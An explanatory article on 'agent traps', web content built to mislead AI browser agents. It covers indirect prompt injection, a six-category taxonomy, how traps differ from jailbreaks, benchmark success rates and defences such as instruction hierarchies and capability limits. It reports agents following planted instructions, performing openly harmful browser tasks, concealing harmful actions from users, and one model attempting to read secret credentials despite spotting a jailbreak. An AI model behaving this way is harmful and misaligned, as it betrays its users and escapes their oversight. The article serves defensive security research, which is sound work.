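# Web-page traps for AI agents: attacks on perception, reasoning and action, and how they differ from chatbot jailbreaks

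## What a web agent does with a page, and what counts as a trap

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts through a browser or other tools to complete a task for a user. It is built around a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary software fetches pages, gives them to the model in a form it can process, and carries out the clicks and keystrokes specified in the model's output. Examples include the browsers Comet, which Perplexity announced in July 2025, and ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI launched that October.

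An agent trap is content placed in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit an agent that processes it. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or the model; the agent only has to open the page. *AI Agent Traps*, published in March 2026 by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced the term and sorted the attacks by the part of the agent they target. Security researchers had already studied several of these attacks.

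### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp for no more than $40. The user types the request once, and the agent then runs in a loop in which it observes the browser's current state, chooses a next step, takes it, and feeds the result into the next round. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, call this the perception-action loop.

The agent first fetches a shop's page. Its request includes the user's cookies, small files that a site uses to recognise a signed-in visitor, so the shop treats the agent as the customer, with access to the saved address and card. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on browser agents, calls this browser state a "session".

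Next, the surrounding software converts the page into a page representation, which is the version the model receives. It can be extracted text, HTML code, a screenshot, or an outline of the page's controls. The software then adds this representation to the context window, which holds all the text and images the model can use to produce its next output. The context window already contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's sentence about the lamp.

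The model then generates text in which it picks out lamps and prices and compares them with the $40 limit (interpretation). Next it chooses a step, such as opening the second result (planning). The output names one or more actions, typically navigate, click, type or finish, and the framework executes them in the browser. The loop repeats as each new page loads, from the product page to the basket to the checkout.

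Each round also adds to the agent's interaction history, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes as a record of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses at every step. A sentence from the first shop may therefore still be in the context window when the agent reaches the payment form. The agent's builder decides how much of this history to keep. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, compares keeping every page snapshot with compressing the past into a light history, and favours compression for long tasks. Some agents also write notes to a memory that lasts beyond the task.

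### What reaches the model

The way a page is converted for an agent determines what the agent can know about it. OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use versions of Claude and Gemini work mainly from screenshots, so they get roughly what a person would see and must scroll to see more. Browser Use, an open-source framework, parses the page's HTML. The WebSurfer agent in the AutoGen framework relies on the accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers maintain for screen readers. Both HTML and the accessibility tree may include a button that is below the edge of the screen. Kang and colleagues note that HTML can also expose content that the page hides from people or displays less prominently.

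Each method has drawbacks. In an example from Vardanyan, a single form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML, while the accessibility tree needed only two entries, a heading and a text box. But the tree's quality depends on the labels the site's developers supplied. Screenshots are poorly suited to precise actions. When Vardanyan tried Atlas in October 2025, it often failed to select the right day in a calendar whose cells measured 24 pixels. Vardanyan's own agent combines the tree with selective screenshots.

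The best page format also depends on the model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared how well models completed tasks using HTML and using the accessibility tree. Stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, did better with the fuller HTML, while weaker open models often did worse. So as models improve, builders have a reason to give them more of the page's code, including text that users don't see.

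### One stream of text

Once the shop's text is in the context window, it is part of the same sequence as the developer's and user's instructions. The model processes all of it through one attention mechanism, which lets each token's representation draw on the others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of any token-level distinction between instructions to execute and data to read.

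Developers use special tags to label each part of the sequence as system text, user request, model output or tool output. A web page arrives under the tool label, so the agent should use its content as information but never follow it as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activations preserve these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the activations. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on the activations.

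The researchers then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of step-by-step reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation under the user tag. The scores depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. Role confusion, measured in the same kind of way, was also associated with successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most.

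Security engineers have dealt with this fault before. Telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. The fix was a separate channel for control signals, which became standard in the 1980s, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model doesn't handle data and instructions separately and only ever predicts the next token.

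Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the warning into a theorem. Take any internal representation and ask whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two sources are equally likely, the lowest error any method can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector still errs once in a hundred cases. At the model's input some overlap is certain, because the word "buy" has the same numerical form in the user's request and in the shop's advertisement. In the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in context, the overlap is one of the paper's assumptions. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect no guarantee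 from such models. It says little about how often a well-trained one will fail.

It also does not cover every design. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports that experimental models receiving system text and user text in separate streams generally resisted injected instructions better than a baseline trained on the same data in one stream. Pant and colleagues likewise exempt systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorises actions. A few lines of ordinary code could refuse any payment above $40, whatever text entered the context window, but they would not stop the agent from buying a bad lamp for $39.

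### Indirect prompt injection

The attack that exploits this missing boundary most directly is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in outside content that a model reads during its work and may follow. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing, as in a jailbreak, where a user crafts input to get past a model's safety training. The paper instead considered an attacker who never touches the system but writes something that the system will later retrieve.

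They tried it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves. At the time, Microsoft's Edge browser had a Bing sidebar that could read the open page, and text on that page influenced the model even when the user could not see it. The paper lists data theft, fraud, self-spreading messages and distorted summaries among the possible results. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. In the lamp purchase, the equivalent is a product description containing a sentence addressed to the agent.

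### The six categories

Franklin and colleagues define agent traps as content elements in a page or other resource, "engineered specifically to misdirect or exploit an interacting AI agent". This definition includes indirect prompt injection, but it also covers content that contains no instructions. For example, a seller might fill a lamp's description with authoritative-sounding praise to bias an agent's comparison. The paper mentions several possible trap-setters, including advertisers seeking covert endorsements, criminals seeking private data and states spreading misinformation. Some site owners also use traps to keep agents away.

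| Category | Target | How the trap works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Uses the gap between what a person sees and what the agent receives |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Shifts the agent's conclusions, usually without an open command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Corrupts stored knowledge or learned behaviour, often with effects that outlast the visit |
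| Behavioural control | Action | Makes the agent use its tools or access for the attacker |
| Systemic | Multi-agent dynamics | Produces failures through the combined behaviour of many agents |
| Human-in-the-loop | Human overseer | Uses the agent to mislead the person supervising it |

The first four types of trap match steps of the lamp purchase, in which the agent converts the page, interprets it, stores what happened and acts. Systemic traps extend to other agents, and human-in-the-loop traps extend to the user who approves the order.

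Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is stronger for some categories than for others. They call certain content injection and behavioural control traps better understood, and describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical danger that they expect to emerge as agents become economically important. They do not rate the other two categories this way, but they cite experiments for both. They also accept that one attack can belong to several categories, and critics can reasonably object to this overlap.

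### Misread pages and tampered models

The words "engineered specifically" exclude pages that mislead an agent by accident. Suppose the lamp costs $38 and delivery adds $9, but the delivery charge appears only in a tooltip. Vardanyan describes a common coding habit that puts such tooltips at the end of a page's code, with no link to the item they explain. An agent working from the accessibility tree could easily miss the connection and overspend, but this isn't a trap because nobody was targeting the agent. Franklin and colleagues likewise distinguish active traps from "passive adversarial examples", which an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations, and they want policymakers to observe the distinction.

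Whether a page is a trap depends on intent, though, which its code doesn't show. A seller who moved the charge into the tooltip because agents miss it there would have set a trap, even though the code would be identical. Fake reviews may mislead an agent as thoroughly as a person, but a strict reading of the definition excludes them if their author had only human shoppers in mind.

A trap also differs from an attack on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Poisoning training data changes the model itself, so the flaw is present wherever the model is used. A trap works, in the paper's phrase, by "altering the environment rather than the model". Its influence ends once the page is gone and nothing from it remains in the agent's history or memory. Greshake and colleagues compared indirect injection to backdoors, which are hidden triggers in a model, but pointed out that injection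 takes less skill and money and almost no knowledge of the model.

One entry in the DeepMind framework, "persona hyperstition", falls on both sides of this border. In persona hyperstition, which the framework lists under semantic manipulation, descriptions of a model's personality circulate online and later shape how the model behaves. The descriptions can reach the model through a web search or through retraining, which does put them in the weights.

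### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report how well a trap works as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a test's definition of success. The rate depends heavily on that definition. In WASP, a 2025 benchmark that Franklin and colleagues cite, simple injections written by people partially diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios but fully achieved the attacker's goal in substantially fewer. An agent that starts following a planted instruction and then drops it counts only toward the partial rate.

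The number of tries matters as much. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker with 15 attempts would get through about 26% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, their success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, also reports that the largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection. These rates are low by earlier standards, but if the 129 scenarios were independent random draws, zero successes would still be statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

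Real attackers look for whatever the test left out and revise attacks that fail, rather than choosing attacks at random. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human red-teamers, people who attack a system with permission to test it, reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

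## How a trap differs from a chatbot jailbreak

A jailbreak is input designed to make a model do something it was safety-trained to refuse. Typically, a chatbot user wants something forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon, and presents the request as part of a story or role-play so that the model will answer it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak formally. Let O be the set of objectives a model may pursue, which developers try to define through safety training, and o₀ the objective in the user's prompt. The prompt is a jailbreak if o₀ lies outside O. The user's identity makes no difference, so building a biological weapon is outside O even when a signed-in researcher asks for it.

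One definition of indirect prompt injection requires that the agent follow an instruction from an unauthorised source and that the resulting action not serve the user's objective. A recipe page that gives an oven temperature meets only the first condition, because an agent helping someone cook should follow it. An email telling the agent to send customer data to a stranger meets both.

The second condition can be hard to apply. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe site contains an instruction for a shopping agent to use a particular payment card. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. But they also accept that paying with that card serves the user's objective, so it would not count as a violation under their own formula.

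### The argument over names

Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. Under his distinction, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself, while prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only if that application joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt.

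Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. OWASP, a security community that maintains a standard list of risks for language-model applications, treats it as one, according to Physea Labs' *What is an LLM jailbreak*. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff describes giving up that view after a discussion on X that involved Willison and Greshake.

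Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, argue that jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap but neither contains the other. They define a jailbreak by its goal, getting past safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding trusted instructions. For example, a disguised harmful request to a model with no developer's prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no trusted instructions to override. An attacker who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has injected a prompt without breaking any safety rule.

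"Agent trap" is defined by separate criteria, which are where the content sits and its intended target. A trap may therefore contain an injection, a jailbreak, both or neither.

### Six points of comparison

| | Jailbreak | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the attack | Usually the user | Someone who controls content the agent reads |
| Who suffers the harm | Often unclear; may be a third party | The user, other people or businesses, or the site |
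| What counts as success | The model produces forbidden content or performs a forbidden act | The agent acts or concludes as the trap-setter intended |
| Is the requested act forbidden in itself? | Yes | Often not |
| What a sound model does | Refuses | Ignores the text and finishes the user's task |
| Where a defence can sit | Mainly in safety training and content filters | Also in source labels, permissions and limits on data flow |

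The first two rows are linked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that a jailbreaker is typically the user, who controls the model's input directly. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) adds that the victim of a jailbreak is often hard to identify. The harm depends on what the user does with the answer. With a trap, the user is usually innocent and often the first to lose money or data.

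An evaluator can usually score a jailbreak by reading the model's reply, but scoring a trap requires checking what the agent did and sometimes what it told the user afterwards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 public competition where, in most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no hint of it. A jailbreaker doesn't need to hide the result, because they are the one who asked for the answer and reads it.

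The difference that matters most for training is whether the requested act is forbidden in itself. Siu and colleagues give the example that the same command to delete a particular file may be routine tidying or sabotage. Code raises the same difficulty. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a study of injections against coding models, points out that insecure code looks like ordinary code and gives a model no comparable cue to refuse.

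Refusal is also the wrong response to many traps. If an agent stopped trying to buy a desk lamp whenever it met a planted sentence, its user would be safe but wouldn't get the lamp. Anyone who can post a review could also block a rival's sales with one comment.

Damianakis and Psounis list several defences that depend on where text came from. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, mark outside text in the prompt, or build the surrounding system so that untrusted data can't redirect the agent. A jailbreak normally passes any check on its source, because it comes from the person the system is supposed to obey. The defender then has to judge the request itself, through safety training or classifiers that screen requests and answers. Restricting an agent's tools limits the damage from either attack.

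### Four cases near the line

A web page can contain jailbreak text, written to switch off the safety behaviour of any model that reads it. Franklin and colleagues call this an embedded jailbreak sequence and list it among the behavioural control traps. Under Damianakis and Psounis's goal-based definition, the text is both a jailbreak and part of a trap. Siu and colleagues would not call it a jailbreak, because they reserve the term for prompts from an authenticated user. Treating it as both is more useful because the agent needs two protections. It should give the page no authority, and it should refuse the forbidden act whoever requests it. The combination also matters because, as Franklin and colleagues note, a jailbreak often prepares for a second step, such as data theft.

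The evidence cited for this type of trap is mixed, however. One 2025 experiment used fake notifications on AndroidWorld, a working Android test environment, with success rates of up to 93%. The notifications overrode the agent's task instructions, which makes them traps, but an agent can abandon its task without breaking any safety rule.

Suppose a user copies a poisoned page into an ordinary chatbot and asks what it means. The whole message is labelled as the user's, although the user didn't write the page, so a defence that relies on labels alone will treat the attacker's words as the user's. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from developers' documents, text quoted inside a user's message has no authority, the same as a web page. The page was already a trap, and pasting it delivers an indirect injection by hand. That injection becomes a jailbreak too only if the attacker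 planted the text to obtain something forbidden. A user who invents a "quoted page" to obtain a forbidden answer is jailbreaking, even though the model may receive the same words.

A user who tells a browser agent to harass someone hasn't set a trap, because nothing in the environment misleads the agent. The request is a jailbreak if the user disguises it to get past safety training, and plain misuse if the user asks openly. The agent should refuse both, which older agents often failed to do. *SafeArena* (2025) tested web agents on 250 harmful tasks and found that some carried out even openly abusive ones, such as posting an insulting message on a forum. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks. The requests succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time when testers gave them directly to a browser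 agent built on the model.

Finally, a page might only distort a chatbot's summary. This is a trap if someone designed the page to do this, but it isn't a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids a favourable summary. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 280 static pages in which instructions planted in the HTML altered 15–29% of summaries, depending on the model. A distorted summary can do harm even if the chatbot has no tools, as long as the reader believes it.

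### Does resistance to jailbreaks carry over to traps?

A developer whose model rarely falls for jailbreaks might expect it to withstand traps too. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model that resists jailbreaks refuses harmful requests however an attacker words them.
2. A trap asks an agent to do something harmful.
3. The model recognises a harmful request in a web page as reliably as in a user's message.
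4. Therefore, a model that resists jailbreaks also resists traps.

Premise 1 is a fair description of the training's aim. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes one method, which pairs 100 harmful requests with disguised versions of them. The model learns to respond to each disguised version with the same refusal it already gives the plain one.

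"Harmful" has a different sense in premise 2. In one example from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The user is harmed by missing the deadline, but marking an email as read is an ordinary action that a good assistant performs on request. Consistency training therefore has no refusal to extend to other wordings, because the model should comply with the plain request. Training it to treat every wording alike would, if anything, teach it to comply with them all.

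The argument also fails where the act is forbidden, because premise 3 is doubtful. In a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. For prohibited content, the rates were 4.8% for direct attacks and 15.9% for indirect ones. For prohibited actions, they were 4.2% and 36.8%. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since participants chose their own attacks and one category of violation had no indirect version. Still, resistance to a user's direct attacks was a poor guide to resistance to planted ones. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a related finding that safety training on text did not transfer to tool calls.

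The best reply to these objections is that jailbreaks and injections exploit a common weakness. Ye and colleagues attribute many attacks of both kinds to models treating text as if it came from a more trusted speaker, though they accept that jailbreaking is broader than this. They tested one method of imitating such a speaker against both chatbots and agents. In chat, it raised the success rate on 313 harmful requests from 0–4% to 17–52% on GPT-5 models, and to above 80% on three others. When agents summarised a web page, ordinary injections stole a file in 0–2% of attempts on all but one model, where the rate was 26%. Adding the imitation raised the rates to 56–70%. If both kinds of attack exploit the same flaw, training that repairs it might help prevent both.

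OpenAI's researchers have evidence that it can. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to obey an instruction hierarchy, which puts the system's instructions first, then the developer's, the user's and finally text from tools. Each exercise had a simple top-priority rule, such as producing a certain data format or keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote lower-priority messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revised them based on what worked. A short program checked each answer, so the team left out jailbreaks, which a program can't grade objectively.

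Even so, the trained model behaved better in both areas. When its system instructions included a written safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Its score on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00, but its score on the public test CyberSecEval 2 rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Human attackers who could revise their attempts broke 11.7% of the exercises, down from 36.2% before the training.

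These results support only part of the original argument. The training taught the model whose instructions take priority, which improved both its safety and its resistance to injection. This doesn't show that teaching a model to refuse forbidden requests will protect it from traps. The perfect score also came from a fixed set of attacks, and the human attackers worked on the training exercises rather than on web pages.

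The instruction hierarchy also has gaps. Guo and colleagues formalise it as a rule that a model follows a lower-priority instruction whenever it is compatible with the higher-priority ones. If a user asks for a lamp under $40 and a page tells the agent to choose a particular lamp at $39, the two instructions are compatible, so on a literal reading the agent should do as the page says. The rule also doesn't cover a page that persuades without giving instructions.

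### StakeBench: two routes into the same agents

Most tests of injection report whether the attack worked, and leave open who paid for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, built StakeBench to measure both. It runs in a simulated online shop with working search, reviews and checkout. Its 12 attack objectives fall into three groups according to who bears the harm:

- Users may have data exposed, orders altered or unwanted purchases made in their name.
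- Sellers may face distorted reviews and ratings, malicious cancellations or inflated orders.
- The platform may see its notices faked, its permissions or procedures bypassed, or agents stuck in loops.

The benchmark delivers attacks by two routes. In the indirect condition, the attacker can write only what a real reviewer or seller could, such as a review, a rating or a product description. In the direct condition, the attacker's text goes into the user's instruction. This "direct injection" is more like the pasted page than a jailbreak in the sense used here, because the attacker isn't the user and isn't trying to defeat safety training.

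The researchers wrote 9 direct and 13 indirect attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of four agent-model combinations, for a total of 3,168 runs. The agents were NanoBrowser, which has separate modules for planning and navigation, and BrowserUse, which runs a single control loop. Each agent was tested with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are 2025 models.

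Each run is described by three measures. Attack success means the agent carried out the attacker's objective through an action. Task deviation means the attack materially disrupted the user's own task. Behavioural irregularity covers loops and erratic navigation. GPT-5 assigned the labels, which matched human judgements in 88–91% of cases on a random half of the runs. Task deviation does not apply in the direct condition, because the attacker has altered the user's task.

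| Agent and model | Indirect: attack success | Indirect: task deviation | Indirect: irregularity | Direct: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% | 3.9% | 79.0% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% | 4.9% | 92.3% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% | 28.9% | 76.9% |

No model was safer in every respect. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate of indirect attacks by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse, where it mainly made the agent more erratic. A score for each model alone would not have shown this difference between the agents.

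In StakeBench, direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones in every combination, the reverse of the 2025 competition. The two tests use "direct" differently. In the competition, participants played the user and tried to make the model violate a policy, which is close to jailbreaking. In StakeBench, the attacker's text looked like the user's request about a shopping task, and an agent has little reason to refuse a customer who wants to change an order. The direct and indirect templates also differed, so the route may not explain the whole gap.

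The indirect attacks also differed by victim. Those aimed at sellers succeeded in 57–60% of runs, depending on the agent, and disrupted the user's task in 35–39%. Those aimed at users succeeded in about 50% but disrupted the task in only about 19%, so many users would have received what they asked for and had no obvious reason to suspect an attack. Attacks counted as harming the platform succeeded in 46–48% of runs on average, but this group overlaps with the other two because the researchers labelled every attack on a user or seller as harming the platform in at least one way. The finding that platform harm is nearly universal therefore partly reflects how the attacks were labelled.

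StakeBench also directly tests the point about harmless-looking acts. Using a template that induces a purchase, Wang and colleagues varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's, and the attack worked best when the two were almost the same. When the attacker's product belonged to the category the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. With a product from another category, the rates dropped to 31% and 28%. When the planted goal wasn't a purchase, they were 6% and 28%.

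Checking one part of a page against another helped some agents resist attacks. In a test with a malicious review that urged cancellation, adding a contradictory star rating cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 19% with GPT-5, but the rate stayed at 86% with Gemini. But an attacker who writes the review also chooses the rating, and can easily make the two agree. In a small separate test, adding false promotional claims to a product's picture raised the product's share of the agent's choices from 10% to 77%. Its share was 23% when ratings were shown and the product's rating was low.

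StakeBench covers one kind of website and tests no defences, so its attack success rates don't carry over to newer or better-protected agents. They also don't isolate how readily an agent obeys a planted instruction, because an agent may get lost before reaching it. When BrowserUse started at the planted text, the purchase attack's success rate rose from 71% to 97%. An agent that only got better at navigating a shop could therefore score worse on this test.

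## Why agents are more exposed than chatbots

The case that agents are more exposed than chatbots rests on four premises:

1. Agents read content that nobody has vetted.
2. The models inside them cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
3. Agents hold access to accounts and tools.
4. Agents act before a person checks.

If all four conditions are true, hostile text can cause an agent to take a harmful action. The first two also apply to a chatbot that searches the web, so a planted sentence can distort its answer. But a person reads the chatbot's answer before acting on it, whereas an agent with a signed-in browser may send money before anyone checks what it is doing.

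Researchers disagree about how often this will happen and how much of the danger good design can remove, though few deny that it can happen.

### Unvetted pages

An agent shopping for a lamp reads whatever sellers and customers have written about it. Almost none of that text is hostile, which is the main reason to doubt that the first premise matters much. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000.

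That is reassuring for an agent that browses the web at random, but less so if an attacker can choose what the agent reads. Anyone can email a user whose agent sorts the inbox, and a rival seller can post a review of the lamp the user wants. Restricting the agent to reputable sites helps only partly, because those sites publish strangers' reviews, comments and job advertisements. A user could approve every page before the agent reads it, but would then have to do most of the reading.

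### Instructions and data

The objection to the second premise grew stronger during 2026. Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which doesn't suggest that it confuses instructions with data. Willison (2026), a long-standing critic of such systems, wrote that training against injections does "appear effective in making these attacks much harder to pull off".

However, a good test record doesn't guarantee the reliability that the premise requires. Even after 6,000 attempts had failed in one case, Willison advised against any production system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

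Results for one kind of agent also transfer poorly to another. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that an injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

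A model can identify a planted instruction as malicious and follow it anyway, for example by switching to German. This happened in six of the 5,200 runs when Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained injections.

The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Models usually separate instructions from data, but how often they fail depends on the model and the setting. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a single failure can do.

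### The confused deputy

How much harm a failure does depends on the agent's access, the subject of the third premise. In computer science, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

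UT Austin's lecture *Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that let Tymshare's customers name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not write to. A customer who named the billing file as the destination could make the compiler overwrite the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write to the file.

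Every access rule worked as its designers intended, but the compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and it used the administrator's authority to carry out the user's request.

Similarly, an attacker can use an agent logged in to a user's accounts to do things the attacker couldn't do directly. Suppose a stranger with no access to the user's mailbox posts a review in the lamp shop, and the review persuades the agent to open the mailbox and forward a message. The mail site sends the message because the user is signed in, and it cannot detect that the instruction came from the review. Anthropic notes that attackers could exploit a wide range of agent actions in this way, including opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

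An agent is harder to protect than Tymshare's compiler. Tymshare's programmers could add a check at the one place where users supplied a file name. Any sentence an agent reads might influence what it does next, so there is no single place to put a check.

Hardy suggests a remedy in the subtitle, "why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is a handle that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a handle to the debugging file instead of its name, and a user who has no handle to the billing file cannot pass one on. For the lamp purchase, the equivalent would be to give the agent access to one shop's basket and permission for one payment of up to $40, but no access to email.

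### Limits on access and on untrusted text

Such limits are an objection to the third premise, because an agent can be given only part of its user's access. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested one version of them with six models from 2025 and early 2026. The models had simulated tools for fields such as finance and education, and users tried to jailbreak them into misusing those tools. In some runs, software outside the model blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output.

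The blocking reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden call ended with personal data in the model's answer. The reduction ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 for GLM-4.7. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

In one log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a role-play jailbreak in its written reasoning but still tried to read four secret credentials, on the grounds that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the attempt in that run, but it would have succeeded without them.

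The blocking rules also flagged 3.8% of the legitimate requests in the experiment, and 14.2% of those given to DeepSeek V3.2, which sometimes fetched more data than it needed. Broader limits rule out whole tasks. For example, an agent with no access to email can't find a delivery confirmation. Narrow rules can also miss attacks. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90% of the time.

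A second approach lets the agent keep its access but stops untrusted text from controlling how the agent uses it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system based on information-flow control. In this kind of design, software labels data by its source and gives the same label to anything derived from it. A rule outside the model can then block a sensitive action that depends on untrusted data, however persuasive the text was.

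This works well when the user's request settles the steps in advance. An agent told to buy the cheapest lamp needs only names and prices from the shop. It works badly when the agent needs guidance from the page, as when a user asks it to follow the seller's instructions for returning a lamp. And when the user wants the best lamp, the agent has to consider the sellers' descriptions, so a dishonest one can still affect which lamp it chooses.

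### Acting before a person checks

The obvious answer to the fourth premise is to make the agent ask the user before it acts. According to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, a press report on the 2025 preview of Claude for Chrome, the extension asked for confirmation before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked it from financial sites by default, which protected users' savings but meant it couldn't help with their banking.

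Willison (2025) reports that, across 123 test cases, attacks on the extension in autonomous mode succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. Safeguards reduced the rate to 11.2%, which Willison called "catastrophic". In a later Anthropic test, where the attacker adapted its methods over 100 attempts per environment, the rate fell to 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Neither comparison isolates the effect of confirmation steps.

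How well confirmation works also depends on what the user knows. Dziemian and colleagues note that users tend to see only an agent's final response, and that the full log of its actions is usually too long and complex to inspect. If a trap has already distorted the agent's comparison of lamps, the user may unknowingly approve the wrong lamp. Many harmful acts, such as marking an important email as read, would not trigger a request for confirmation.

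The designer could require approval for every click, but the agent would then save the user little work on the shopping. In practice, an agent has to ask about a few kinds of action and carry out the rest unchecked. The fourth premise therefore applies only to actions that don't require approval, and an attacker can look for harmful ones among them.

### The same model in a chat and in an agent

Even if all four premises hold, safety training might still stop the worst acts. Several teams have tested this by comparing how a model responds to similar harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. The requests came from the user, so these experiments measure refusal rather than resistance to traps. They are still relevant because a trap designed to cause a forbidden action has to get past the same refusal.

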